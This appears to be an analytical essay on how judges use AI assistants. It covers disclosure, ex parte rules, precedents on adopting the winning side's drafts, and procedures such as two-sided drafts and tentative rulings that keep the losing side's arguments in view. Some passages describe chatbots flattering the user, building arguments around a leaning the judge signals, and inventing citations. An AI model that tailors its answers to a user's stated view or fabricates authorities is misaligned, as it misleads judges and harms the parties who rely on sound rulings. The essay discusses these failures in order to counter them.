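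Under this formula, when an order is wrong, the parties can ask one person to correct it, and an appeal court or disciplinary body can hold that person to account. Judges Neals and Wingate traced their errors to an intern and a clerk, but they still had to withdraw the rulings and explain themselves. Without the formula, the judge might blame the software and the vendor the prompt, with nobody obliged to fix the error. The formula also gives judges who would rather not check a draft a selfish reason to do so.

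But judges are responsible for the orders they sign, however they reached their decisions. A second judge with the same motion and the same leaning might ask the assistant for the best case that the stop was unlawful, put the resulting point to the prosecutor at the hearing, be satisfied with the reply and deny the motion. Her order might be word for word the same as the first judge's. The formula applies equally to both judges, who are fully responsible for their orders, even though only the second gave the driver's argument another chance to change her mind.

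Personal responsibility also gives judges more reason to check that their citations are real than to look for contrary authority, because they are blamed only for faults that someone finds. A fabricated citation can embarrass a judge within days, since the losing side's lawyer has every reason to look it up. A one-sided search is harder to notice, because the citations are genuine and, in a close case, the result is defensible. Responsibility might even encourage one-sided searches, since a judge who expects criticism will want her ruling to look unassailable, and the easiest way to achieve that is to ask the AI for more support.

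No rule can ensure that a judge has an open mind, because no one can check. Courts regulate what they can see, which is mostly the finished text. Judges have also relied on clerks for generations with no written duty to test what the clerks told them. But a rule could require judges to take particular steps, much as courts already require notice and a hearing.

### Should judges have to disclose their use of AI?

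For now, most of these judges do not have to disclose that they used AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary reasons that judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Federal guidance recommends that judges consider whether to disclose AI use, and California's advisory standard does the same for content given to the public. A judge who briefly considers disclosure and decides against it has complied with both. California's binding disclosure rule applies only when a published work consists entirely of AI output, so one sentence written by a person is enough to avoid it. Los Angeles uses the same threshold. Colombia goes much further by requiring judges to record their prompts.

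The best argument for a duty to disclose is that a judge may consider material the parties had no chance to answer. Texas Bar Practice links disclosure to the ban on ex parte communication, meaning private contact about a pending case without the parties present. Under the American Bar Association's model code, a judge may consult her own staff in private, but if she wants written advice on the law from an outside expert, she must tell the parties beforehand and let them respond.

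Much of the disagreement is about whether a chatbot is more like a clerk or an outside expert. It does a clerk's work when it builds a chronology from the filings, but it is closer to an outside expert when it adds information from outside the record. A single answer can do both, so a rule based on the type of tool would not work well. New York's judicial trainers have similarly asked whether AI-assisted decision-making might sometimes be comparable to unauthorised reliance on people who aren't judges.

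A second argument is reciprocity, because it looks odd for a court to make witnesses declare their AI use when the judge owes them nothing similar. *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?* (Browning, 2025) reports that by early 2025 more than sixty American judges had adopted orders or rules on AI use by the lawyers and litigants before them. The first, from a federal judge in Dallas, required everyone to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked what it drafted. In England, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended in October 2026 that witnesses and experts declare AI use in their statements and reports.

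Courts have some reason to require less disclosure of AI use from judges than from witnesses and lawyers. A witness statement is evidence, and its value depends on being the witness's own recollection. Lawyers certify their citations so that the judge knows somebody has checked them. A judgment contains its own reasons, which anyone can assess without knowing who wrote them. But this assumes that everything important is in the judgment, and an argument that an AI summary left out won't appear there. New York is at least consistent, since its advisory committee proposed a rule for lawyers that doesn't require disclosure either.

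Browning, a retired appeal judge, argues that using AI to research and draft opinions threatens public trust, and that transparency is part of the solution. Transparency may help over time, but in a particular case disclosure could easily reduce trust, because a tenant who learns that software summarised her brief may doubt a sound ruling. A judge who discloses also takes a risk that a more secretive colleague avoids. The Cartagena judge, for example, could probably have escaped constitutional review by saying nothing. A general duty to disclose would reduce this unfairness, but only if courts could catch the judges who ignored it.

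The main objection is the secrecy of deliberation, on which the Chubut court relied when it restored the burglary conviction. Judges need to try out ideas in private, including bad ones, which is a serious problem for any rule that would publish prompts. Suppose the traffic-stop judge asks for the best argument that the stop was unlawful, gets a good one, and rejects it after careful thought. If she must publish the exchange, the defence will quote it on appeal as an argument from the judge's own files. Next time, she may ask only for support, or not ask at all, so a rule meant to protect the losing side could discourage judges from asking for arguments that might help it.

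One could reply that if the argument was good, the judge should share it with the defence and explain why it failed. This is plainly better for the parties in that case. Whether it is better overall depends on how many judges would stop asking AI for arguments if they had to do this, which nobody has measured.

The objection is much weaker against a short statement of how a judge used the tool. The British tax judge wrote one without revealing anything about his deliberations.

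The usual precedent for not disclosing AI use is the law clerk, whose memos the parties don't normally see either. But a clerk works for the court, owes it confidentiality and normally works from the file. Over a year, the judge also learns how far to trust a clerk, while she may not know how far to trust a model that the vendor updated last week. Clerks also use AI themselves, which weakens the precedent further, because keeping their work secret can hide that use, sometimes from the judge.

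The DC Courts' *AI Internal Use Policy* (2025) offers a modest remedy for that last problem. Supervisors may, but need not, require their teams to disclose AI use in preparing court work. The disclosure stays within chambers, so the objection about deliberation doesn't apply, and a judge who knows that software wrote the memo can read the briefs with more suspicion.

A disclosure rule is also hard to write because its effect depends on which uses of AI trigger it. Far more judges in the federal survey used AI for legal research than for drafting, so a rule limited to drafting would affect far fewer of them and would miss the stage at which first views form. If the rule covered research, judges would soon add a standard sentence to the end of every ruling, especially now that ordinary search and word-processing programs include AI, and the parties would stop reading it.

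Mandatory disclosure seems well justified when AI output introduces facts or law that the parties haven't addressed, because they then have something specific to answer. It seems hard to justify for proofreading or a timeline of the filings. In either case, the parties would learn little about confirmation bias, because a notice such as "The court used AI for legal research" doesn't show whether the judge asked for cases supporting both sides or only the side she tentatively favored.

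### Do judges follow the rules?

There is very little evidence, and most of it measures whether courts have adopted policies. Sawicki's count for California, for example, shows that courts made a choice but doesn't show what their judges did afterwards.

Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that about a third of the judges in the federal survey permit or encourage AI use by the people who work for them, 20% formally prohibit it and nearly 18% discourage it. Most of the rest had no official policy, although the interim guidance had gone out more than four months earlier. Two litigants in the same courthouse may therefore have judges with opposite rules and no way of finding out. The survey did not test whether staff followed their judges' rules.

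The withdrawn rulings in New Jersey and Mississippi came before the federal guidance, so they don't show whether judges follow it. The New Jersey ruling does show that a ban on AI may fail, because Judge Neals's intern had ignored one.

Judges' private use of AI may make the limits on tools hard to enforce. Jaitley and colleagues found that 38% of federal judges used AI daily or weekly outside work, compared with about 22% at work, and that judges who used it privately were more likely to use it in their work. New York's policy covers court work on any device, including a judge's own phone, but the court system is unlikely to know what a judge types into that phone at home.

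The most useful figure from trials of approved AI tools would be how often judges check a summary and still miss an omission, but most trials have measured other things. New York tested Microsoft's Copilot Chat with more than 200 judges and employees over two months and received mainly positive feedback, which shows only that people liked it. The English pilots are more relevant because they also examined how much human checking the output needed, according to Scottish Legal News.

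Enforcement through judicial ethics has barely begun. Browning counted only two ethics opinions on judges' use of AI in the United States by spring 2025. At the end of that year, New York's judicial ethics committee had still not formally answered a question on the subject.

A court can easily check whether a judge attended the training, used an approved product and cited authorities that exist. It is harder to check whether she read the documents, and harder still to show that she failed to "account for" confirmation bias. But the court could use its approved tool's records, with judges' names removed, to count how often a request for one side's authorities was followed by a request for the other side's across all its judges. If this happened in only one case out of twenty, the court would know that its judges could be following every rule on verification and still getting authorities mostly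 for one side.

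## Procedures that keep the parties' arguments in the decision

Few rules written for AI require a judge to look for the argument that would defeat her tentative view. Older law protects that argument better, because courts have long dealt with judges who take advice in private or sign text that someone else wrote.

### Clerk, private adviser or the winner's lawyer

In adversarial systems, the parties normally choose the issues, and a judge who thinks they have missed something important should usually ask them about it before relying on it. European human-rights law also generally gives parties the right to see and comment on any evidence or observations filed to influence the court. It is debatable whether that right covers a chatbot's answer to a judge's own query, since nobody files that answer, but a party has the same reason for wanting to reply to it.

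The American Bar Association's *Rule 2.9 Ex Parte Communications*, part of its model code for judges, is more specific. Judges must not investigate the facts of a case themselves, and when they consult their own staff they must try to avoid receiving facts from outside the record. A judge who accidentally receives an improper private communication about the substance of a case must promptly tell the parties what it contained and let them respond. This requirement fits chatbots well. Suppose the traffic-stop judge asks a chatbot for a timeline, and the answer adds, unprompted, that drug dogs in her county are often wrong. She could tell both lawyers in one email. The National Center for State Courts (2024) suggests only that AI output could arguably fall under the rule, so for now a cautious judge has to apply it by analogy.

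Defenders of AI drafts usually compare them to a clerk's work. The Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* argues that every objection to AI drafts applies equally to the work of clerks and staff attorneys, who have drafted for American judges for over a century. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, tells his colleagues in *You Already Know How to Do This* that anyone who has worked with a law clerk already knows how to use AI in chambers. If the comparison holds, the judge has to supervise the software but doesn't owe the parties notice or a chance to reply.

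Comparing AI to a law clerk seems right for a summary of the filings but is harder to accept for a draft ruling, and even people who make the comparison don't always apply it consistently. In *Artificial Intelligence for Lawyers and Judicial Officers* (2026), a nonbinding guide, staff of the Ohio Board of Professional Conduct advise judges to treat AI like a first-year law clerk. But they also advise judges not to let it write the first draft of a decision, which first-year clerks do all the time.

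When a judge asks a chatbot whether nervous drivers are usually hiding something, the software is closer to a private adviser. Judges may read treatises and articles without telling anyone, and a note to Maine's version of the rule, *Me. Code. Jud. Cond. 2.9*, explains that parties should reasonably anticipate this. The parties can read the same treatise. They might anticipate that a judge will ask a chatbot, but they can't look up the answer the judge got, and the same question may produce a different answer next week. If the comparison to a private adviser fits, the judge should give the parties the answer and time to respond.

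When a judge has chosen a result and wants reasons for it, the best comparison for an AI draft is an order written by the winning side's lawyer, though fewer people make this comparison. In the case that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985), a trial judge issued a short memorandum finding, with reasons, that the city had refused a woman a job because of her sex. The judge then asked her lawyer to expand the memorandum. The city objected to the lawyer's text in detail, and the judge's final findings differed considerably from it.

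An appeal court thought the judge was wrong to ask the winning side for findings after announcing the result. The Supreme Court disagreed. According to the extracts in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), it criticised judges who copy the winner's text and recognised that a lawyer who knows he has won may exaggerate. But it held that even copied findings are the court's own, so an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly wrong. Findings in an AI draft that a judge signs unchanged would probably get the same protection.

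The appeal court's objection is a problem for the early American adopters, whose main safeguard is to decide first and have the software draft afterwards. The judge in *Anderson* also decided before requesting a draft, but gave reasons for the decision, let the losing party respond to the draft, and then changed it. A judge who privately tells an AI assistant to deny the motion and explain why skips all three steps. In a 1983 case that LLRX quotes, Maine's highest court sent a judgment back partly because the trial judge had asked the winner's lawyer for findings without giving any reasons. Without those reasons, a draft by a lawyer or by software cannot reliably state why the judge decided the case that way.

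The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010) concerned a much worse process. A Georgia judge privately asked the State's lawyers to write the opinion rejecting a death-row prisoner's claim that his trial lawyers had failed to investigate his head injury. The judge adopted their text word for word, although it described statements by a witness who had never testified. The Supreme Court listed three features of this process that it had never ruled on: the private request, the lack of any chance for the other side to criticise the text or offer its own, and signs that the judge may not have read it. It left their lawfulness undecided and told the lower courts to determine whether the findings still deserved a presumption of correctness. The Death Penalty Information Center's *After Remand from U.S. Supreme Court* (2025) reports that a federal court vacated the death sentence in 2017.

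A judge who privately gets a one-sided draft from an AI assistant reproduces the first two features. An important difference is that the software has no client, but it can still write like a hired advocate if she tells it who should win. The history of proposed orders also suggests that busy judges may not read such drafts carefully. The Death Penalty Information Center describes a study in which 34 of 40 judges had adopted every finding the state proposed, verbatim, in every case. The Marshall Project's *The Death Penalty Case Where Prosecutors Wrote the Judge's Opinion* (2016) describes an Alabama judge who signed an 89-page order within one business day and left the word "Proposed" in the title.

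Whether a judge can treat AI output like a clerk's memo depends on what she asked for. She can treat a summary that way, but she should show the parties any facts or law the AI adds from outside their submissions. If she asked for a draft supporting a particular result, she should let the losing side respond to it.

### Before the judge consults the software

After reading the briefs and before opening the AI assistant, a judge can protect her initial view by writing a short note of the result she favours, how sure she is and the weakest point in her reasoning. In the first of the Spanish experiments, people who had judged a case alone lost most of their advantage once they saw the AI's wrong rating. Recording the weakest point might help when she sees the AI's answer, because it gives her a specific question to investigate, but the experiments didn't test this.

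Schlegel, in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, warns judges not to turn to AI before they have reviewed the record, heard the arguments and worked through the hard questions, because the software tends to build an argument around any conclusion the prompt signals. He suggests that beginners start with issues where they already know the answer, such as a straightforward motion to suppress. This is a sensible way for judges to learn how far to trust a tool, but it is unlikely to show them when their own answer is wrong.

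Schlegel (2025) turns this advice into ten phases in *AI in Chambers*. In the first, the judge reads the briefs and record, does preliminary research and settles the direction of the review, all without AI. Law360's *Judges On AI* describes a judge who similarly "bookends" AI use with independent analysis. The drawback is that the judge has to do the reading that many people hope AI will do for her.

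Writing the note may also make the judge more committed to her view, as writing a draft might. Stating a probability and a weakness should commit her less than writing out full reasons, though nobody has measured how much less. A reasonable compromise is to write the note only when the software will propose or argue for a result. If she just wants a timeline, the software is less likely to sway her, and she might do better to leave her view unwritten.

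Once a judge has a leaning, she needs to keep it out of her requests to the tool, which takes almost no effort. Samantha Jessner, one of the judges testing Learned Hand in Los Angeles, told Wu that she may ask it for the controlling authorities in California on a subject, a request that doesn't reveal who she thinks should win. Schlegel's sample prompts include requests for a memo that takes no position and for the facts that one party emphasises and the other ignores.

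But her leaning can also reach the software through earlier conversations. Schlegel's guide says judges can leave on the setting that lets a chatbot refer to them, because it doesn't affect the training of the model. That addresses confidentiality, but leaving the setting on creates a risk of sycophancy. If the judge typed on Monday that she was inclined to deny the motion, her leaning may affect the answer to a neutral question on Tuesday. She should start a new session with memory and chat history turned off. Courts could also test how much each product responds to a stated leaning, using a secure environment under their own control, such as the one Ho and Martin (2026) propose in *An AI Playground for the Courts*.

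A judge can also word a question in a way that favours one side without stating a view. Dominguez Braswell suggests software that has the judge frame the issue herself and then shows her version beside the parties'. If hers matches one brief almost word for word, she may have adopted that side's view of the case without noticing.

### Arguing the other side

A judge who requests one draft ruling gets reasons for one result. She could request two from the same record, one granting the motion and one denying it, with the same length limit and an instruction that each address the facts least favorable to its result. A clerk might need days to write the second draft, so few judges would ask for it. Software can produce it in seconds, although the judge still has to read and check it.

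The closest evidence is Suttle and Lillis's experiment, in which models deferred less to a user when they had both sides' arguments. The judges were also models, so the experiment can't show whether reading two drafts would make a human judge more willing to change her mind, or whether she would just find one more convincing because she already agreed with it.

Two equally polished drafts can also make a one-sided motion look close, because software will write an opinion even when a clerk would say it "won't write". The instruction about bad facts should help. If a draft can uphold the stop only by ignoring the video, she can see what is wrong with it. It may also help to start with the draft she disagrees with, since the order of the arguments affected the AI judges and may affect people too.

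A quicker procedure is to prepare one draft and then ask the AI for the best case against it, in a new session that contains the draft and the briefs but not the conversation that produced the draft. The traffic-stop judge could ask for the driver's strongest appeal. *Chambers Guidance*, by Ball and Liberato, lists brainstorming counterarguments among the suitable uses of AI in chambers. But judges in the Pakistani trial rarely asked for criticism, so courts probably can't rely on judges to think of it themselves.

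Schlegel's guide has a version of this step, but puts it before drafting. The judge asks for the strongest argument for the ruling under appeal and then tells the software to take the opposite position. His sample prompts for the later stages tell the software to check for missed issues, misquotations and overstatement. These checks would catch an argument the draft leaves out, but might miss one it answers badly.

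A model will find fault with almost any draft if asked, so a judge learns very little from the fact that it raised an objection and has to assess the objection on its merits. If she rejects five weak objections, she may become more confident in her draft than she should be. She can reduce this risk by comparing the model's objections with the losing side's brief, which may contain a better one.

The request may also turn up a precedent that neither side cited. Ehrlich (2026) notes in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* that Westlaw, a legal research service, advertises a tool that finds the most relevant authority missing from both briefs. Finding such a precedent is useful, but if it could affect the result, the parties should have a chance to argue about it before the judge rules.

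### Letting the parties answer the draft

All these steps depend on the judge's willingness to question herself, but the parties don't have to rely on that if they can see the draft. Ehrlich, a California appellate lawyer, imagines a court that openly presents an AI-drafted tentative ruling and asks, "Counsel, what has the analysis gotten wrong?" He has argued before the Riverside appeal court and heard its judges discuss a tentative opinion as though none of them had helped write it.

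That detachment might make judges more willing to abandon a draft. But Ehrlich also points out that a judge too busy to write a tentative ruling may be too busy to check one. The California and Arizona figures are too small to show how much the parties' responses would make up for a judge's lack of checking, and they come from drafts written by people, not AI.

The parties also need enough time to respond. Konik describes a procedure at the New Mexico Court of Appeals for relatively simple appeals, in which one judge sends the parties a proposed ruling of about a page and a half. The winning side need not respond. If the losing side opposes the proposal in writing, the judge can schedule a full hearing, recommend that three judges adopt the proposal, or issue a new proposal on different grounds. A trial court could borrow much of this procedure. A short proposal is easier to answer than ten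 AI-generated pages, and replying in writing gives the losing lawyer time to look something up.

Abramowicz and Colby (2009) go much further in *Notice-and-Comment Judicial Decisionmaking*, proposing that courts publish draft opinions and invite written comments from anyone, much as American government agencies do with draft regulations. They consider showing drafts to the parties a good start but "inadequate", because lawyers can't always develop a full criticism at a hearing and judges may miss the details of a spoken answer.

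Their best example is a 2008 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court barred the death penalty for raping a child. The Court relied partly on a national consensus against the penalty and implied that federal law didn't allow it. A few days later, a blogger pointed out that Congress had added it to military law in 2006. The parties had missed that law too, so showing them the draft might not have helped.

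To limit the burden, Abramowicz and Colby would cap the length of comments and require lawyers to certify that their comments did not repeat earlier ones. Levin explains that agencies must consider and respond to significant comments, but Abramowicz and Colby would not allow a decision to be reversed because the judge failed to respond. They think concern for reputation would often be enough to make judges respond, and suggest that experts could review a sample of final opinions to see whether judges had dealt fairly with strong comments.

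Inviting outside comment makes sense for rulings that set rules for everyone. On an ordinary motion in a lease dispute, few outsiders would comment, and the trial judge would have little reputation at stake. A duty to answer the losing side's main objection would be more useful there and would require little writing. But because software can now produce a fluent answer to any objection in seconds, judges would have to write the answer themselves for the duty to encourage thought.

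### Keeping the prompts

If a judge's AI assistant saved every prompt and answer, an appeal court could see how she had used it. The Georgia death-penalty case shows why this might matter. The Supreme Court sent it back partly because nobody fully knew what had happened between the judge and the State's lawyers. In another case that LLRX quotes, a trial judge had adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief. The appeal judges knew he had read it because the winner had listed some 94 places where he had made changes, but they still considered his findings inadequate. A saved AI draft would allow the same comparison, but edits are evidence only that a judge read the draft, not that she considered the other side.

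The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that chambers track their use of generative AI, although the state doesn't yet require disclosure. Storing these records costs little, but if losing parties could get them in every appeal, judges might stop asking AI for arguments against their own drafts.

Appeal judges could inspect the records privately, and only when something in the ruling suggested a problem, such as a reference to a witness who never testified. This would protect most deliberation, but it would miss competent, one-sided rulings that show no sign of a problem. Routine inspection would catch more of those rulings, but it would also do more to discourage judges from asking the AI useful questions. A narrower rule seems better for now. Courts would keep all the records, show the parties any output that brings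 in outside facts or law, and leave the rest sealed unless an appeal court had a specific reason to open it.

### The traffic-stop motion from filing to ruling

The table applies these steps to the motion to exclude the pills. The times are invented and don't include reading the briefs, watching the video or holding the hearing, which the judge should do anyway.

| Day | Step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
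| 1 | Reads the briefs, watches the video and writes a note: deny, 60% sure, but nervousness may not be enough | 5 minutes |
| 2 | In a new session, asks for a neutral timeline and the facts each side leaves out, then checks them | 20 minutes |
| 3 | Reads two short drafts, starting with the one that grants the motion | 45 minutes |
| 4 | Edits a tentative denial and asks in another new session for the driver's best case against it | 15 minutes |
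| 5 | Sends both sides the tentative ruling, says that AI helped to draft it, and allows a week for short replies | None |
| 12 | Reads the replies | 30 minutes |
| 14 | Holds the hearing, decides and compares the decision with her note | None |

Suppose the timeline shows that the officer finished writing the ticket at minute 10, and that the driver's story didn't change until minute 14. The change in his story can't justify holding him for those four minutes, so the prosecution has only his nervousness to rely on. Neither brief mentioned this. The judge checks the times against the video and adds a question to the tentative ruling about what else the officer knew by minute 10. If the prosecutor can point to something in the police report, the denial may stand. Otherwise, the judge should probably grant the motion.

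If she had asked the software only to confirm her view, she might never have noticed the gap. A judge who kept track of the time while watching the video could have found it without software. The procedure gives her several chances to find it, and the later steps give the lawyers a chance too.

The whole procedure takes her almost two extra hours per motion. A judge with 20 contested motions a week would need another 38 hours, so she could use it only for close or important ones. For the rest, she might keep only the note and the request for arguments against her draft, which would take less than seven hours a week. The extra week for replies matters little where motions wait four months for a hearing, but it matters more if the driver is in jail.

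The steps can also interfere with one another. If the assistant stores the judge's note, as Dominguez Braswell's proposed software would, the part that writes drafts must not be able to read it, or the judge's requests will no longer be neutral. Saving the exchange on day 4 makes the judge less likely to ask a frank question. And if she follows Schlegel's advice literally and hears argument before turning to AI, the parties cannot answer the draft at that hearing. She could allow a second round of written replies, or use AI only for the timeline until after the first hearing. The extra round is probably worthwhile for a difficult motion, but for most others it would be simpler to send the tentative ruling first.

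### Litigants without lawyers

Sending out a draft ruling helps least when the losing side has no lawyer. Sacramento, like some other California counties, has a 4 p.m. deadline for requesting argument, and the Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Tentative rulings* warns that most people without lawyers have never heard of this system. Some come to court and find that the judge has cancelled the hearing. The library also tells them that judges very rarely change their minds, which may be honest advice but does not encourage them to appear.

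Generated tentative rulings could discourage more parties from responding, because a tenant who could have answered one plain paragraph may give up when she receives ten pages of confident legal prose. The court could send her the ruling directly, with a one-page explanation of the expected result, the fact it depends on and how to reply. Software could draft that page, but someone would have to check that it didn't leave out her best point. The court could also hold the hearing unless she chose to cancel it.

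A tenant could use a chatbot to write her reply. Pennsylvania's ethics board says these tools may help people who represent themselves, but may also disadvantage those without access or technical skill. Even a tenant who uses one well risks citing a case that doesn't exist, and the English guidance on spotting AI-written documents might make a judge suspicious of her genuine points too.

The steps the judge takes alone therefore matter most in these cases. If she asks for two full drafts, the tenant's side gets a competent version of the argument the tenant couldn't write. The landlord may fairly object that the judge has become his opponent's lawyer. She can partly answer this objection by making the same request for both sides, staying within the issues the papers raise, and showing both parties any new argument before she relies on it.

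Courts should also be careful about what they infer from silence. When two lawyers read a tentative ruling and neither asks for a hearing, they have probably decided that the ruling isn't worth contesting. But a tenant without a lawyer who doesn't reply may never have seen it. Before the ruling becomes final, the judge should at least reread the tenant's papers and check that the ruling answers them.
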